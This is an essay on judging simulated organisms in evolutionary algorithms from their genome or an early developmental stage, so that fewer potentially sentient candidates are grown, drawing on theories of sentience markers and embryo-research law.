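# Evaluating simulated organisms before they develop sentience-relevant capacities

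## Why simulated evolution might cause suffering, and the case for judging organisms early

Simulated evolution uses a computer program to breed organisms or other designs through inheritance, random variation and selection. Engineers use it to search for designs they would otherwise have to work out by hand. To find how a robot should move its legs to walk, for example, they test a population of candidate controllers, copy the best ones with small changes, and repeat. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies living systems by building imitations of them, also use it to watch evolution happen.

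The organisms in present programs are mostly very simple, and nobody has good evidence that they feel anything. The worry is that larger programs might produce sentient organisms, meaning ones capable of experiences that feel good or bad to them. Selection produces many candidates and rejects most of them, so a long run could then contain an enormous number of short and unpleasant lives. One possible remedy is to score each candidate from its inherited description, or from an early stage of its development, and discard the low scorers before they could plausibly feel anything.

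### How simulated evolution works

The program starts with a population of genomes. A genome is the inherited description from which the program builds an organism. It might be a list of numbers, one for the strength of each connection in an artificial nervous system, or a set of rules for growth. The resulting body, nervous system and behaviour are the phenotype. The simplest programs translate the genome directly into the phenotype. In others, the organism grows from one or a few cells through successive stages, and may then learn from experience.

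Next the program measures fitness. Usually the programmer writes a fitness function, a procedure that runs each organism through some task and returns a number, such as the distance it walked or the food it gathered. Some simulations have no such function. Their organisms share a virtual world, and an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves. In both cases, an organism's mature fitness is how well it would do by the simulation's own standard once fully developed.

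The program then picks the fittest organisms as parents and builds a new generation by copying their genomes with random changes (mutations), often mixing the genomes of two parents. If it keeps a population of 1,000 and breeds from the best 50, it rejects 950 organisms every generation. After 2,000 generations, it has built two million organisms and rejected 1.9 million of them.

The method doesn't strictly require such a harsh cut, but there are good reasons for one. A random change to a working design usually does nothing or makes it worse, so improvements only turn up among many failures. Harsh selection also speeds up improvement. If fitness follows a bell curve, the best half of a population averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best tenth about 1.75, and the best hundredth about 2.67. The offspring inherit some of that advantage. The returns diminish, though, because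 selecting the best hundredth instead of the best tenth takes ten times as many candidates per parent and raises the parents' advantage by only about half.

Rates of rejection are similar in nature, though nobody chooses them. In a population of steady size, each parent leaves, on average, about one offspring that goes on to breed. If every female produces 200 young, half of them male, then about 198 of the 200 never breed. Kahane, in *Was Evolution Worth It?*, uses this fact to argue that most sentient lives in the wild are bad for the animals themselves. Many species produce huge numbers of young and invest little in each one, and in many of these species more than 90% die early in life. They die of hunger, disease, exposure or predation, often within days, so they have little time to enjoy anything that might compensate for their suffering. Natural selection does not make these deaths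 less painful, because the pain of dying has no effect on how many offspring an animal leaves. Kahane cites a published criticism of the argument and grants that its strength depends on which animals are sentient, being nearly conclusive if fish can suffer and somewhat weaker if only mammals can.

A faithful simulation of nature would reproduce all of this, but an engineer's breeding program doesn't have to, because it can reject a candidate by halting the computation instead of starving it. The remaining concern is what the candidate goes through while it is being scored, which could still be quite bad if the fitness test relies on hunger, injury or pursuit.

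### How much suffering could be at stake

The concern dates back to at least 2011, when *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) suggested that a superintelligence might run vast numbers of simulations of evolution on different kinds of planets to learn what extraterrestrials exist, and that most of the simulated animals would die in pain soon after birth. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) lists simulations of evolutionary history among the research projects that could contain vast numbers of suffering minds, and adds that researchers who wanted frequency data would presumably run many such simulations.

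Nobody knows whether a simulated organism could be sentient. Saad estimates about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress does not halt in the next century, and about a 25% chance that, if they do, nobody will run them on a large scale. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 45% chance that somebody will. They are one philosopher's judgements about simulated societies of every kind, not evolution in particular. Still, taking precautions does not require certainty. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one of them hears what may be a knock from inside. It would be reckless for them to go ahead because the sound might have been the wind.

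Drescher (2026) estimates the scale of the problem in *Welfare Biology and AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 May 2026, and calls evolutionary simulations "suffering factories". Drescher imagines a far future in which an artificial superintelligence powers its computing with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of orbiting collectors that captures the sun's output. The superintelligence wants to know what values intelligent species tend to evolve, because it expects to trade or fight with other superintelligences, perhaps ones it can never contact. So it simulates the last 500 million years of animal evolution, neuron by neuron.

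| Quantity | Drescher's high-end case |
|---|---|
| Neurons alive at any moment | about 10²⁵ |
| Simulated time | 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Neuron-seconds in one run | 1.6 × 10⁴¹ |
| Computing per neuron | 10⁷ operations per simulated second |
| Computing for one run | 1.6 × 10⁴⁸ operations |
| Computing power of the swarm | 10⁴² operations per second |
| Time for one run | 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or 18.5 days |

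Drescher also calculates the total neuron-seconds by multiplying the number of neurons that have existed since the Cambrian period, just under 10³⁷, by the average lifespan of the animals they belonged to, about 10⁴ seconds. The result is within a factor of two of the first estimate. Drescher rounds the running time to three weeks, which is fair for 1.6 × 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds, but with 10⁴¹ a run takes under twelve days.

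Two of Drescher's inputs look doubtful, but correcting them moves the estimate in opposite directions. Drescher assumes that each operation uses a million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, the sun's whole output would then power about 1.3 × 10⁴¹ operations a second, and the swarm would have to run at about 40 degrees above absolute zero to reach 10⁴². Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the same detailed neuron model at 1.2 million operations a second, about an eighth of Drescher's figure. The two corrections nearly cancel, so a run still takes between two and three weeks.

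One run would not settle much, since evolution depends heavily on accident. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a million runs give results a thousand times as precise as a single one, and they take about 50,000 years. (Most of that precision comes cheaply. Ten thousand runs already give a hundredfold gain, so the other 990,000 buy only a further factor of ten.)

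Drescher then counts organism-seconds of potential experience: about 10³⁸ in a run and 10⁴⁴ in a million runs, equal to some 500 trillion years of Earth's present biosphere. The comparison with Earth is less informative than it looks, because a million runs of 500 million years total 500 trillion years however many animals live in each. Drescher also writes that each run contains about 10²² organisms, but that is the number alive at any one moment. If each lives for 10⁴ seconds, which is under three hours, a run contains about 10³⁴ lives. This difference matters because early evaluation is meant to reduce the number of lives. The number of lives is also less certain than the number of organism-seconds, because it depends on the average lifespan. If that were thirty hours, a run would contain about a tenth as many lives but the same number of organism-seconds.

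Much also depends on which animals can suffer. Most of Drescher's 10²² organisms are nematodes (tiny worms) and arthropods, the group that includes insects. Shulman and Bostrom get the same 10²⁵ neurons from only 10¹⁹ insects. If insects might feel something but nematodes do not, the number of organisms that could suffer is probably about three orders of magnitude lower.

The purpose of the simulation matters more than any of this. Drescher's figures are for a simulator who wants to study evolutionary dynamics and so cannot leave the neurons out. A simulator interested only in the values of the civilisations that emerge could model a few thousand humans and their precursors in detail and approximate the rest statistically, so that most of the background animals would have no experiences. Drescher puts this low-end case near the level of Earth's present biosphere "or below", and it could be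 far below. With 5,000 detailed individuals alive at any moment, a million full-length runs contain about as many organism-seconds as Earth's invertebrates live through in two and a quarter hours. A second of human life may well count for more than a second of a worm's, but the two kinds of simulation differ by eighteen orders of magnitude in organism-seconds. Drescher's estimate shows that an enormous amount of suffering is physically possible, but gives little idea of how much to expect.

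### What it takes to measure fitness

Shulman and Bostrom instead asked whether engineers could create human-level artificial intelligence by rerunning evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution within a single year would take a machine capable of between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the neurons were. (Their own inputs give a lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. They then asked how much of that computing an engineer could avoid, and some of their answers bear directly on early evaluation.

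Judging organisms early may not work when the goal is to evolve intelligence. The fitness function typically takes the most computation of any part of an evolutionary program, and Shulman and Bostrom think that a fitness function for intelligence plausibly has to simulate brain development, learning and cognition. An infant's brain does not yet show how well the adult will reason. If intelligence can only be measured once a brain has grown and learned, measuring it requires the capacities that early evaluation is meant to prevent.

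But they also think a program could plausibly test an organism's competence in far fewer operations than it would take to simulate its brain for a natural lifespan. They point out that AI programs often work in very abstract surroundings, such as a world of symbolic mathematics or a simple game tournament. Shorter tests would help reduce suffering, but they are not quite the same as early evaluation. A short test shortens the organism's life without moving the test to a time before the organism can feel, because a grown brain could feel even if it ran for only ten minutes.

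Shulman and Bostrom come closest to early evaluation when they observe that natural selection keeps producing mutations that have been reliably lethal in the past, and makes no use of statistical similarities in the effects of different mutations. A program could instead score genomes against a record of changes that had ruined earlier organisms, and avoid building new organisms with those changes. A statistical model of that record could also predict the effects of untried changes. Shulman and Bostrom do not say how much computation this would save. They say that eliminating all of natural selection's inefficiencies, such as selecting mostly for traits other than intelligence, could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows.

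Those savings in computing don't necessarily reduce suffering. A mutation that kills an embryo before it has any nervous system uses processor time but presumably hurts nobody. For welfare, the candidates worth catching are those that would otherwise live long enough to feel something before they fail.

### Early evaluation as a loop

In ordinary simulated evolution every genome becomes an organism and every organism takes the test. Early evaluation puts one more step in between.

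For the same population of 1,000, the program generates 1,000 genomes by copying and mutating the previous generation's parents. It gives each candidate an early score, computed either from the genome alone or after growing the candidate to a fixed early stage. It discards the 900 candidates with the lowest scores and grows the other 100 to maturity, so 100 mature nervous systems form instead of 1,000. It lets these 100 learn and then measures their mature fitness. The best of them become the parents of the next 1,000 genomes.

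The program can also improve its early scoring during the run by comparing the early scores of the 100 survivors with their mature fitness. It has no mature fitness data for the other 900. A careful designer might therefore let a few randomly chosen low scorers mature, to check whether the program was rejecting good candidates. Those few would be additional sentient lives, and the designer would have to count them as a drawback of the method.

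Engineers already save computing with early-stopping algorithms, which end unpromising trials partway, at whatever point saves the most money. Early evaluation works similarly, but it has to stop a trial before the organism might be able to feel, regardless of how much money that saves.

Scientists who experiment on animals in Britain must follow the "three Rs": replacement (use methods without animals where possible), reduction (get comparable information from fewer animals) and refinement (cause the animals less pain). Bostrom suggests that similar rules might guide research on some digital creatures. Early evaluation is mostly reduction, but it is also partly replacement, because it uses an early stage that cannot feel instead of an adult that perhaps can.

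### The argument in four premises

No single text appears to make the whole case for early evaluation. Tomasik, Saad and Drescher describe the danger, Shulman and Bostrom describe the waste in natural selection, and Bostrom proposes a rule of research ethics that could accommodate a remedy. The argument below is a reconstruction that combines these parts and adds the missing steps.

1. The development of a simulated organism includes a stage that surely lacks sentience-relevant capacities.
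2. Information available at that stage predicts mature fitness well enough to select on.
3. A program that selects at that stage therefore needs fewer sentient lives to reach the same result.
4. Discarding a candidate at that stage does it no wrong, or less wrong than growing it would.

If all four hold, anyone who runs a simulation of evolution that would otherwise contain sentient organisms has a moral reason to evaluate them early. This reason is not yet a duty, because early evaluation might take too many resources, a gentler test might do more good, or it might be best not to run the simulation at all.

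In the first premise, a sentience-relevant capacity is a feature that some serious theory counts as evidence of sentience, such as integrated sensory processing or learning from reward and harm. The premise requires only that there be some stage at which the organism is clearly not sentient according to every serious theory, and the bare genome can be that stage. No one needs to know what sentience is or exactly when it begins. The same idea underlies the "nonperson predicate", a proposed test that would pass a computation only if it was certain not to be a person.

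The second premise is a matter of degree, naturally measured by the predictive correlation, r, between early score and mature fitness across all candidates. At r = 1 the early score ranks the candidates perfectly, so the program never needs to grow the poor ones, while at r = 0 discarding by early score is no better than discarding at random. How high r must be depends on how many candidates the program discards and how much it matters if a good one is lost. It also depends on the simulation's purpose, since early discarding may distort the evolutionary process that some researchers want to study.

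The third premise is a separate claim from the second because it concerns the whole search, whereas r describes a single round of selection. A program that discards 90% of its candidates early, and occasionally loses an excellent one among them, may need more generations to reach the same result, and each extra generation contains sentient organisms. The net reduction in sentient organisms is the number avoided by discarding candidates early minus the number in any extra generations.

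The fourth premise is the only purely moral one, included because a candidate that cannot feel yet might still have some claim on whoever made it. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, argue that some artificial organisms may come to deserve moral consideration for their own sake, and that their creators may have special obligations to them, like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet. Such an obligation is a reason not to create miserable creatures. If it begins before sentience, it could also be a reason not to start a creature and then discard it. The premise therefore includes a weaker alternative. Someone who thinks that discarding an early-stage organism wrongs it can still accept the argument, as long as growing it into a short and painful life would wrong it more.

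## Which capacities matter, and when they appear in a developing organism

The first premise, that development includes a surely non-sentient stage, is easiest to defend for the bare genome, a stored string of symbols that does nothing. The premise becomes more doubtful at later stages. But a designer can presumably learn more about the adult from later stages, and so will want to wait as long as is safe. The safe waiting time depends on which capacities matter and when they appear.

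### Damage detection, responsiveness and intelligence

In nociception, specialised nerve cells called nociceptors detect damage or things likely to cause it. In humans this usually leads to pain, but the two are separate, since a person pulls their hand back from a hot stove before they feel anything. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, compares nociceptors to the light-detecting cells of the eye. Finding nociceptors in an animal shows that it has a basic prerequisite for pain, just as finding light-detecting cells shows that it has a prerequisite for conscious vision. In a simulated organism, the equivalent of a nociceptor might be a single number that rises when the body hits a wall.

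Behaviour is not a reliable guide to sentience. People constantly adjust their grip on a cup without being aware of it. Even learning from reward doesn't need a brain. In one experiment that Birch reviews, single neurons taken from a sea slug learned to fire more often after a reward signal. Conversely, some patients who respond to nothing are conscious, as *Consciousness in the Brain* points out. So a simulated embryo's stillness doesn't show that it is safe to run.

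Intelligence and brain size are also poor guides to sentience. Birch thinks a computer emulation of a mouse's brain could well be sentient even if it did nothing impressive, and that an impressive language model might not be sentient. Some neural organoids, which are clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, have about a million neurons, roughly as many as a bee. Birch regards the bee as a serious candidate for sentience but present organoids as poor ones, because the organoids lack anything like a working brainstem. A designer who breeds organisms for intelligence therefore can't use their intelligence scores or neuron counts to judge when they might begin to feel.

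### What the markers imply

Nobody can observe sentience directly, so researchers look for markers of it. Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence establishes a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people design precautions. An "investigation priority" doesn't meet this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch's candidates include all adult vertebrates, adult insects, octopuses, crabs and lobsters. Birch classes insect larvae, spiders, snails and nematode worms as investigation priorities, and puts plants and single-celled organisms in neither category.

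Much of this classification is based on neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory that the basis of sentience is in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. Circuits there combine information from the senses, the animal's own movements and its bodily needs into one model of the animal in its surroundings, and use that model to choose what to do next. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that the central complex, a structure in the insect brain, does much the same job.

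A central network that weighs an organism's needs against the risks of meeting them might let it compare options it is not yet experiencing. Bumblebees seem to do this. When choosing between heated feeding pads, they will accept a hotter pad if they expect sweeter sugar there, and they choose before they land. A hungry nematode will cross a drying surface to reach food, whereas a well-fed one won't, but this probably depends on a single connection between two neurons that makes a hungry worm less sensitive to the threat. Birch counts only the bee's behaviour as evidence of sentience. On this view, the latest safe stage for evaluating a simulated organism comes before a central network starts weighing needs against risks.

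Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a different marker, unlimited associative learning. An animal has this capacity if it can learn the value of a new combination of stimuli or a new sequence of actions, even when the reward is delayed, and can build further learning on what it has learned. Sea slugs do not seem to have this capacity. They learn to withdraw their gills at a warning signal, but Birch finds no clear evidence that they can learn about novel stimuli or across gaps in time.

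Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed unlimited associative learning as a sign that a lineage of animals has evolved consciousness. It's a poor guide to when an individual first becomes sentient, because an animal has to go through many trials to show such learning and might already be sentient during all of them. A designer therefore can't conclude that a stage is safe just because the organism hasn't yet learned anything sophisticated.

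Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2025) draw the indicators in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* from several neuroscientific theories. They assume for the sake of argument that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and treat each indicator as raising or lowering the probability of consciousness. Some indicators require an elaborate brain. Global workspace theory, for example, requires many specialised systems that compete to place information in a limited shared store, which then makes it available to all of them. Other indicators could appear in a very small network. Recurrent processing theory requires only feedback loops in sensory processing, and one form of the agency indicator requires only that an organism learn from feedback and select its outputs in pursuit of goals.

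A designer could easily build both recurrence and learning from feedback into a network of a few dozen units. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* argues that neither, by itself, establishes that an artificial system feels anything. But the first premise requires a stage that surely lacks sentience, and a lack of good evidence for sentience is not nearly enough to show that. A cautious designer would therefore stop the simulation before the first sensory loop runs.

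Even in humans, estimates of when sentience begins can differ widely depending on the theory used. If sentience requires mature circuits in the cortex, it cannot begin before about 24 weeks of pregnancy. If the midbrain is enough, it might begin at around 12 weeks. Birch recommends taking precautions from the earliest estimate supported by a credible, evidence-based theory, which is currently 12 weeks.

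It is tempting to treat each missing marker as reassurance. How much reassurance it gives depends on a ratio, as *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* explains for the case where an indicator is present:

P(C | I) / P(¬C | I) = P(C) / P(¬C) × P(I | C) / P(I | ¬C)

Here C means that the system is conscious and I that it displays the indicator. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the same rule works for an indicator's absence. Suppose someone thinks an organism at a certain stage has a 10% chance of being sentient, or odds of 1 to 9. If an indicator is nine times as likely to be absent in a non-sentient organism as in a sentient one, its absence lowers the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%.

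A missing marker is evidence against sentience only if the organism could have displayed it. An embryo without muscles can't tend a wound, however much the wound hurts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives such inapplicable indicators a likelihood ratio of exactly one, so odds of 1 to 9 would stay at 1 to 9. Most of the behavioural tests that Birch uses for animals don't apply to embryos, so a designer would learn nothing from them about the stages that matter most for early evaluation. The ratios for indicators that do apply are uncertain, because researchers estimate them from humans and animals and have no artificial systems already known to be sentient or not.

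### If no simulation can feel, or if very simple things can

Everything so far assumes that a simulated organism could be sentient. Biological naturalists deny this because a simulated nervous system isn't alive. They hold that consciousness needs a living, organic substrate, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* explains. Integrated information theory leads to a similar result. It ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects within a system, so consciousness would depend on the wiring of the chips, which is the same whether they simulate an embryo, simulate an adult or run unrelated software.

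If either view is right, early evaluation prevents no suffering and only wastes some effort. But someone would have to be extremely confident that one of them is right to reject early evaluation on that basis. A person who is 70% sure that no digital computer can feel should cut their estimate of the expected suffering in a simulation by 70%, which is a small correction compared with the eighteen orders of magnitude between Drescher's high-end and low-end cases.

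Such confidence is hard to justify. When Chandaria and colleagues combined the main theories in one probabilistic model and applied it to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how much they trusted each theory and how they read the evidence. They present the range to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that people should remain agnostic even about an AI that has all the indicators. Agnosticism is not a reason for less concern, because it leaves open the possibility that the system suffers.

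On other theories, the threshold is so low that an organism might cross it before it has any neurons. On some organismic views, the relevant capacity is sensing and regulating one's own internal state. Chandaria and colleagues note that a simple organism might then count as conscious without anything resembling a global workspace. A few biologists go further and attribute sentience to plants or bacteria. Birch replies that these ideas are speculation without empirical support. Plants and embryos develop in very flexible ways, but this isn't evidence of sentience, because in animals sentience is a product of development and doesn't guide it.

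| If sentience depends on | Latest clearly safe stage in a simulation |
|---|---|
| a body made of living cells | every stage is safe |
| the physical wiring of the hardware | the stage makes no difference |
| a global workspace | before the specialised systems connect to one another |
| central weighing of needs and risks | before signals from the senses and the body meet in one network |
| feedback in sensory processing | before the first loop runs |
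| regulation of one's own internal state | before the body starts to maintain itself, perhaps as a single cell |

Researchers who score genomes as stored data can largely ignore this disagreement, because a stored string of symbols has no experiences under any of these theories. If they want to grow an embryo before scoring, they have to either accept Birch's view over the theories in the last row or choose growth rules under which the embryo does not yet regulate itself.

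### The sentience gate

A designer needs a test like the nonperson predicate, which Yudkowsky described in *Nonperson Predicates* in 2008 for a different problem. He worried that an advanced AI trying to predict people might build models of them so detailed that the models were themselves people, and then delete billions of them as it discarded its hypotheses.

Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate takes a computation and returns 0 or 1. It must return 1 for anything that is a person and may return either value for anything else, so only a result of 0 is conclusive. Arbital's *Mindcrime* calls 0 "Definitely not a person" and 1 "Don't know".

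A predicate can avoid the forbidden mistake by returning "Don't know" for every computation. It's harder to write one that also clears computations complex enough to be useful, and Yudkowsky admits he has no nontrivial example.

The sentience gate is Yudkowsky's test with sentience in place of personhood. It lets a stage run only if we can confidently class it as non-sentient. It has to block more than Yudkowsky's version, since a mouse can presumably suffer without being a person. It applies only to the stage at which the program scores and discards candidates, because the survivors will grow up in any case.

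Wrongly clearing a stage is much worse than wrongly blocking one. In the example of 1,000 candidates, if the gate wrongly clears the early stage, 1,000 sentient lives begin in each of the 2,000 generations, as they would without early evaluation, although the 900 discarded in each generation are shorter. If the gate wrongly blocks a harmless stage, the designer has to use an earlier and probably less informative one, which makes the search less efficient.

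Birch warns against demanding absolute certainty that sentience is absent. If people took strong precautions whenever they lacked proof of this, they would have to stop taking organs from brain-dead donors whose spinal cords still work. Doctors accept these donations because, on practically every serious theory, a spinal cord alone is not enough for sentience. Birch calls this level of confidence "moral certainty", and it seems a reasonable standard for the designer to meet at the gate. Isolated cells, ordinary tissue and limbs that move by local reflexes would pass.

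The gate would not let through everything that fails to qualify as a sentience candidate. Birch wrote in 2023 that no language model qualified, mainly because good tests were lacking rather than because anyone could be sure the models felt nothing. An embryo might fail to qualify for the same reason, so the gate should block investigation priorities as well as candidates.

Arbital lists several reasons to expect that a good predicate will be hard to find, and two apply directly to simulated development. First, whoever writes the predicate has to know at least one property that every person must have, or one that guarantees something is not a person. Second, no predicate can approve a whole class of programs in advance if the class is flexible enough to compute anything, because one of those programs could encode a mind. Growth rules can easily be that flexible. Suppose a designer notices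 that organisms in early trials never have a nervous system before their fiftieth step of growth, and so approves the first fifty steps for all future genomes. A later genome may build a working brain by the fortieth step, and selection may even favour such genomes. So the gate has to check what each organism has grown, regardless of its age.

A reader commenting on Arbital's page warns that a sufficiently complex test might itself create a mind. Running a simulated organism to find out whether it feels pain, for example, would defeat the purpose of evaluating it before it can feel pain.

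The designer of an evolutionary simulation has an easier task in one respect than Yudkowsky's AI. The AI needs to establish that a model good enough to predict human beings is not itself a person, and some of the best models may be people. The designer only needs to establish that organisms lack sentience-relevant capacities at a stage informative enough to tell promising candidates from poor ones, and can choose growth rules that keep this stage simple.

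### Where laws draw the line

Regulators have faced a similar problem with real embryos and have generally started protection at events that are easy to check. European Union Directive 2010/63, on animals in research, protects live vertebrates and cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid). The vertebrates it protects include larvae once they feed independently and mammalian fetuses from the last third of their normal development. It also covers procedures on younger animals that will live past these points and are likely to suffer later as a result of the procedures.

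A fixed fraction of development is convenient, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed state of the nervous system. Guinea pigs are born with open eyes and can soon run about, while mice are born blind and helpless, so their brains are at quite different stages during the last third of gestation. A simulation that stopped every organism at two thirds of its growth would probably have a worse version of this problem, because evolved growth programs could differ more than those of guinea pigs and mice.

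The feeding rule also has a problem, because it protects zebrafish only from five days after fertilisation. (Birch writes "fledging", but the count runs from fertilisation.) By then the larva has about 100,000 neurons, a hundredth of the adult number, and experimenters have found that it shows many of the same pain-related behaviours as adults. Birch concludes that the five-day rule may well be an error.

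Many countries allow research on human embryos only up to 14 days after fertilisation. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended this limit in 1984 because the primitive streak, a structure that gives the embryo a head end and a tail end, appears on about the fifteenth day. After that the embryo can no longer split into ordinary identical twins, and the committee took this as the beginning of an individual. Sentience had little to do with the choice, but the committee also considered what the limit would be if only sentience mattered. One option was to set it, for safety, a few days before the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close at 22 or 23 days.

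Birch thinks even this is far too cautious. An embryo whose neural tube has just closed still has no brainstem and shows no recognisable response to injury. Pressure to extend the limit has grown since 2016, when laboratories first managed to keep embryos alive that long. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its support for the rule in 2021, the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in 2024. A 28-day embryo is past the committee's line for sentience but more than a month short of Birch's.

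German law on chicken eggs has come closest to following the evidence on pain. Laying breeds produce as many males as females, and hatcheries used to kill the males on the day they hatched. Germany banned this from 2022, so hatcheries began to determine the sex of embryos before hatching and destroy the male eggs. Starting in 2024, the law was originally also going to ban destroying eggs from the seventh day of incubation onward. The government then commissioned research on when chick embryos might first feel pain.

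Researchers at the Technical University of Munich recorded electrical activity in the embryos' brains and measured how their heart rate, blood pressure and movements changed after a painful pinch of the beak. They first found organised brain activity on day 13 of the 21-day incubation, and responses to the pinch a few days later. Parliament moved the limit to day 13.

A seven-day chick embryo already has neurons, so this limit does not restrict hatcheries to embryos without them. It assumes that neurons are not enough for pain until the brain shows organised activity. That is plausible, though electrodes could miss faint activity. A simulation would at least remove that doubt, because researchers could read the exact state of every simulated neuron.

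### A larva, a worm and an instant network

A simulated organism can be immature without being pre-neural. A free-living larva, such as a caterpillar or a young fish, looks and behaves quite differently from the adult, but it already finds food and avoids danger, and it needs a working nervous system to do so.

Fruit fly larvae have nerve pathways that respond to intense heat. Barron and Klein base their case for insect sentience on the central complex, which is visible in immature form by the last larval stage and develops greatly during metamorphosis. Birch finds limited evidence on insect larvae and makes only comparative claims: an adult is more likely to be sentient than a larva, and an older larva more likely than a younger one. A sentience gate would have to block the larva. The designer could still score the egg, as long as the program stopped before the nervous system became active.

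The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a harder case, because even the adult might not be sentient. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have known how they connect since the 1980s. In 2014 the OpenWorm project used an early software version of this nervous system to control a Lego robot. The robot stopped when something touched its nose and moved forward when the programmers stimulated its food sensor, although nobody had programmed it to do either. The software was far from a full emulation, because the wiring diagram doesn't show how strong the connections are or how experience changes them. A single neuron in the worm can also do complicated things, such as combining the position of the head with the strength of a smell in order to steer.

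The philosopher Liz Irvine argues that the real worm meets many of the usual criteria for pain. Birch disagrees, because the worm's behaviour seems to follow directly from its present stimuli. But he doesn't think anyone can rule out sentience, and he classes the worm as an investigation priority. A faithful emulation deserves the same treatment, so the gate should return "don't know".

Researchers already evolve networks of about this size, and few of them worry about it, but a strict gate could block some of this work. One study that Birch describes used simulated robots with 410 neurons each. The connections between the neurons could not change during a robot's lifetime, which made the robots simpler than the worm in important respects, but a strict gate would still block them if those connections formed any feedback loops.

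Such research need not stop. The gate identifies stages that are surely safe, and many of the stages it blocks are probably harmless. Discarding most candidates at the 300-neuron stage would be much better than growing every one into something like an adult fly, with 100,000 neurons and the ability to learn. Birch thinks simulated organisms of the larger kind should count as sentience candidates if they evolved behaviour such as tending wounds and weighing injury against reward. Discarding at 300 neurons would then reduce the risk, but it would not satisfy the first premise as it stands.

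In the last case, the program builds the organism's whole network from the genome in one step, so there is no developmental period and no embryo to examine. The bare genome might therefore seem to be the only safe stage.

But a network that the program has built and not yet run is also just stored data. It has the adult's full wiring, but no signal has passed through it, and on the theories that locate sentience in computation, it can't experience anything until it runs. Neurons in a biological brain begin to fire while they are still connecting, whereas a simulated brain can be complete and entirely inactive, as long as its growth doesn't depend on activity. The latest safe stage in a simulation may therefore come later than in any animal, after the nervous system has formed and before it starts working.

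Under recurrent processing theory, a designer could probably go slightly further and run the network for a single pass, sending signals once from input to output without any feedback. But Chandaria and colleagues describe recent evidence that language models have something like a global workspace within a single pass, with successive layers doing what feedback does over time. Researchers dispute how far the comparison holds, and a small evolved network would have far fewer layers. Still, the absence of feedback does not show for certain that a network lacks these capacities. It is safer to score the wiring without sending any signals through it, and without calculating the network's responses step by step, which would amount to running it.

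## How a simulated genome becomes a body and a nervous system

An encoding is the scheme a program uses to turn a genome into a phenotype. Whether a simulated organism passes through a stage that is both safe and worth scoring depends on its encoding. Some encodings grow the organism from one cell over hundreds of steps. Others calculate the whole nervous system at once, so the organism never has a body without neurons.

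### Direct, indirect and developmental encodings

A direct encoding lists an organism's parts one by one. In NEAT, a popular method for evolving neural networks, every connection has its own gene, so building the network is little more than copying the list. Such an organism has no useful equivalent of an embryo. A program that stopped halfway through the list would produce half of the adult network, and the order of the genes would determine which half. The designer can score either the genome or the finished network before running it, and the two contain the same information.

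Direct encodings work poorly for large networks. *Indirect encodings*, a textbook chapter on evolving neural networks, gives the example of a four-legged robot. Controlling one leg is much like controlling another, but a direct encoding has no way to reuse a good leg controller, so the search has to find it four times. Researchers have mostly used NEAT, which encodes networks directly, for networks of at most a few thousand connections.

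An indirect encoding stores rules for generating the phenotype, and can use one description of a leg to produce all four legs. This can make the genome much shorter. A table showing which of 1,000 neurons connect to which others has a million entries. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) constructs a series of genomes in which adding a fixed number of symbols doubles the number of neurons, and so quadruples the size of the table. Ten such additions multiply the number of neurons by 1,024. Only very regular networks compress this well, because there are far more possible tables of that size than short genomes.

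A developmental encoding is an indirect encoding whose rules act in successive steps, and it is the only kind of indirect encoding that has embryos. Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, also distinguish developmental encodings, which unfold over time, from other indirect encodings, which can produce the phenotype in one step.

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's 2003 taxonomy of developmental encodings covers approaches ranging from simulated cell chemistry to grammars that rewrite strings of symbols. It compares them with biology on five dimensions: how cells take on their roles, how connections reach their targets, when developmental events occur, how well development withstands mutations, and how genomes gain new genes. Connection targeting and developmental timing matter most for early evaluation because they determine when a signal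 could first travel from a sensor to a muscle.

### A grammar run for four steps

The biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced rewriting grammars in 1968 to describe how plants grow. Such a grammar starts with one symbol and replaces every symbol in the string at once, much as many cells in a body divide at the same time.

A grammar for a very simple worm needs only six rules. E (the egg) becomes HT, H (the head) becomes SN, T (the trunk) becomes GG, N (a nerve bud) becomes A, G (a body segment) becomes M, and A (an unconnected neuron) becomes W. The other three symbols don't change. S is a sensor, M is a muscle, and W is a neuron that connects the nearest sensor to every muscle behind it.

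| Step | String | What the organism has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | E | an egg |
| 1 | HT | a head and a trunk |
| 2 | SNGG | a sensor, a nerve bud and two segments |
| 3 | SAMM | a sensor, a neuron without connections and two muscles |
| 4 | SWMM | the same parts, with the sensor now connected to both muscles |

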